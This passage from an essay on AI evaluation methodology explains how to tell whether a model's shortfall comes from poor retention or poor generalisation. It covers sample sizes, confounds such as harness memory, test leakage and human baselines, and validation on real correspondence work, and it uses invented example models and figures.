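| Includes zero and extends further | Undecided |

The rule applies only if M is clearly below H, because otherwise there is no shortfall to explain. The tester should also use the extra run to measure the gaps in the other order, and call the result mixed if the verdict changes.

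D is noisier than a single gap because it contains R twice. If the three scores vary equally and are equally correlated, the variance of D is three times that of R − M, which raises the standard deviation from 0.4 to about 0.69. Detecting a D of 10 points would take about 377 families. With 126 families, the smallest detectable D is about 17 points, and the 95% interval is about ±12 points.

Birch's D is −45, so 126 families would be more than enough to call it generalisation-limited. Alder's D is −5, with an interval from −17 to 7, so its verdict is undecided. Retention is Alder's largest single gap, and people who blame poor memory might object that the rule compares it with the other two combined. But they claim that today's models would be good at most jobs if they could keep what they learn, and with perfect retention Alder would still be 30 points below a skilled person.

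A D of −5 means little before the correction for length. If length caused 6 of Alder's induction points, and padding left its score from memory unchanged, then D would be +1. The tester would need over 37,000 families to detect a difference that small.

### How distance and length change the answer

Alder might get a different verdict at each distance. These figures are again invented, with 126 families at each distance and a closed-book score of 20 throughout:

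| Distance | H | R | M | R − M | H − R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another letter | 92 | 84 | 45 | 39 | 8 | Retention-limited |
| A spreadsheet in French | 90 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 30 | Undecided |
| An engineering drawing | 80 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 50 | Generalisation-limited |

Both camps could cite this table as evidence. Someone who uses Alder for routine letters would see a capable system that keeps forgetting, while someone who gives it unfamiliar work would see one that can't apply what it has been shown.

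Alder's retention gap is small in the bottom row because having the drafts in its context raises its score there by only 10 points, so it has little to lose by forgetting them. The small gap doesn't mean that its memory works better at a distance. The share of the benefit that remains in a new session, (M − C)/(R − C), is 39% for letters, 38% for the spreadsheet and 50% for the drawing. The tester should publish this share beside the verdict, because a model that generalises weakly can have a small retention gap even if its memory is bad.

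Longer tasks also bias the verdict towards generalisation. They give a system more chances to make mistakes, so H − R may grow even if it understands the rules equally well. The tester should first check that the longer tasks in her set are harder. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

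When a task's history is too long to fit in the context, the harness has to cut or summarise some of it, so R no longer tests perfect retention. Memory losses then lower R and count as poor generalisation. For such tasks, somebody who knows the rules should pick out the relevant drafts and put only those in the context. This makes R easier in another way, because the system no longer has to find them.

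Three distances and three lengths give nine verdicts for each model. If D were truly zero in every case and the verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one false verdict would be 37%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any that a user might prefer not to report. The tester should also name one combination of distance and length in advance as the main result, and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a group with few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet got an estimated horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled down the fitted curve.

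### How a verdict goes wrong

A harness can store information for the model. If its designers know that clients care about dates, they may have it save every date format automatically. M then rises and D falls, so the model looks generalisation-limited even though it would have forgotten the format by itself. To check for this, the tester can put a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model gains nearly as much from experience, the gain probably comes from the harness. The reverse error is also possible, as GPT-6 Astra's lower score in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness showed. The verdict therefore applies to the model and harness together, and a claim about the model alone requires testing it in at least two harnesses.

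If tasks have leaked, the model's closed-book score will be too high for common conventions to explain. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent leaks, but the tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see.

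Secrecy doesn't stop a company from training on the format, for instance with a million invented clients. R would rise while H stayed the same, so the verdict would shift towards retention-limited even though the model generalised no better elsewhere. The tester can detect this by holding back some families in an unpublished format, such as recorded complaints instead of drafts. A large fall in R on those families, without a similar fall for people, would suggest that the company had trained on the published format.

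Scores near the bottom of the scale also produce a false verdict. If R is 6, the retention gap can't exceed 6 points unless M is negative, so the system will look generalisation-limited however bad its memory is. Snorkel AI reports that scores in its patient-survival series stayed near zero with and without experience, which makes the series almost useless for comparing memories. Near the top of the scale, if both people and models score 98 with the drafts in the context, a gap can appear only in retention. The checklist in *BetterBench* (2024) includes stating a metric's floor and ceiling, along with human and random performance. The tester can also pilot the families on other models and drop those that are too easy or too hard.

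The choice of people affects the verdict as much as the choice of model, because each extra point on H lowers D by one. If the tester recruited experts who scored 15 points higher, Alder's D would fall from −5 to −20, and its verdict would change from undecided to generalisation-limited even though Alder itself had not changed. Giving the humans better tools would have the same effect.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* criticises the human figures for ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved each puzzle, but the average person solved only 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and a puzzle counted as attempted once someone had looked at it for more than five seconds. People had a fixed time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had good reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault are developing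 a rival test, but their criticism is sound, and so is their remedy of publishing the whole distribution of human scores. The tester should calculate D for both the median person and the top quarter. She should also report how many people took part, how she recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks of developers who report chemical and biological evaluations.

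Finally, the supplied information may contain the solution. Answers in the rule sheet don't change D, because D doesn't include F. Answers in the drafts are a bigger problem because they raise R, which makes a system that merely copies appear to understand everything and lack only a memory. The tester can run the same copying program on the drafts as on the rule sheet.

### Checking the verdict at work

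A benchmark could avoid all these faults and still fail to predict how useful a system is in a job. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their positions on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. People didn't necessarily prefer the models that did better on the puzzles, and puzzle scores were also a poor guide to performance on tasks such as extracting names from text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks instead of trying to measure intelligence.

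Their evidence is stronger against puzzles than against a benchmark with hundreds of varied families, and a preference isn't the same as usefulness. But even varied families leave out much of what makes a job difficult, such as colleagues who disagree or clients who don't know what they want. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, adds that evaluating agents on accuracy isn't enough, because they also have to be reliable. An office may prefer an assistant that always makes the same known mistake to one that makes fewer but random mistakes.

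The best check would be to run the same conditions on real work. Suppose a company that handles correspondence for many clients spends six months dividing each client's requests at random among three copies of an agent and an experienced employee. One copy loses its memory every night (C). Another keeps its own notes (M). For the third, a person who knows the client adds the relevant past corrections to its context (R). The employee provides H. A supervisor corrects each letter before it goes out, without knowing who wrote it, and every correction goes to both M and R.

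The outcome is the share of letters that need no correction. If the difference between the copies varied from client to client as much as in the earlier calculation, 126 clients would be enough to detect a 10-point retention gap. The supervisor should also record whether each correction repeats an earlier one, applies an earlier lesson to a new case, or concerns something nobody had mentioned. Patel complains that human employees improve over months and models don't, and comparing the first month with the sixth would test this directly.

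To validate the benchmark, the company would have to repeat this with several systems, including some classified as retention-limited and some as generalisation-limited. When a person picks out the right corrections, the retention-limited systems should improve a great deal, and much more than the generalisation-limited ones. If both groups improved by about the same amount, the benchmark's verdict would be a poor guide to what limits models at work.
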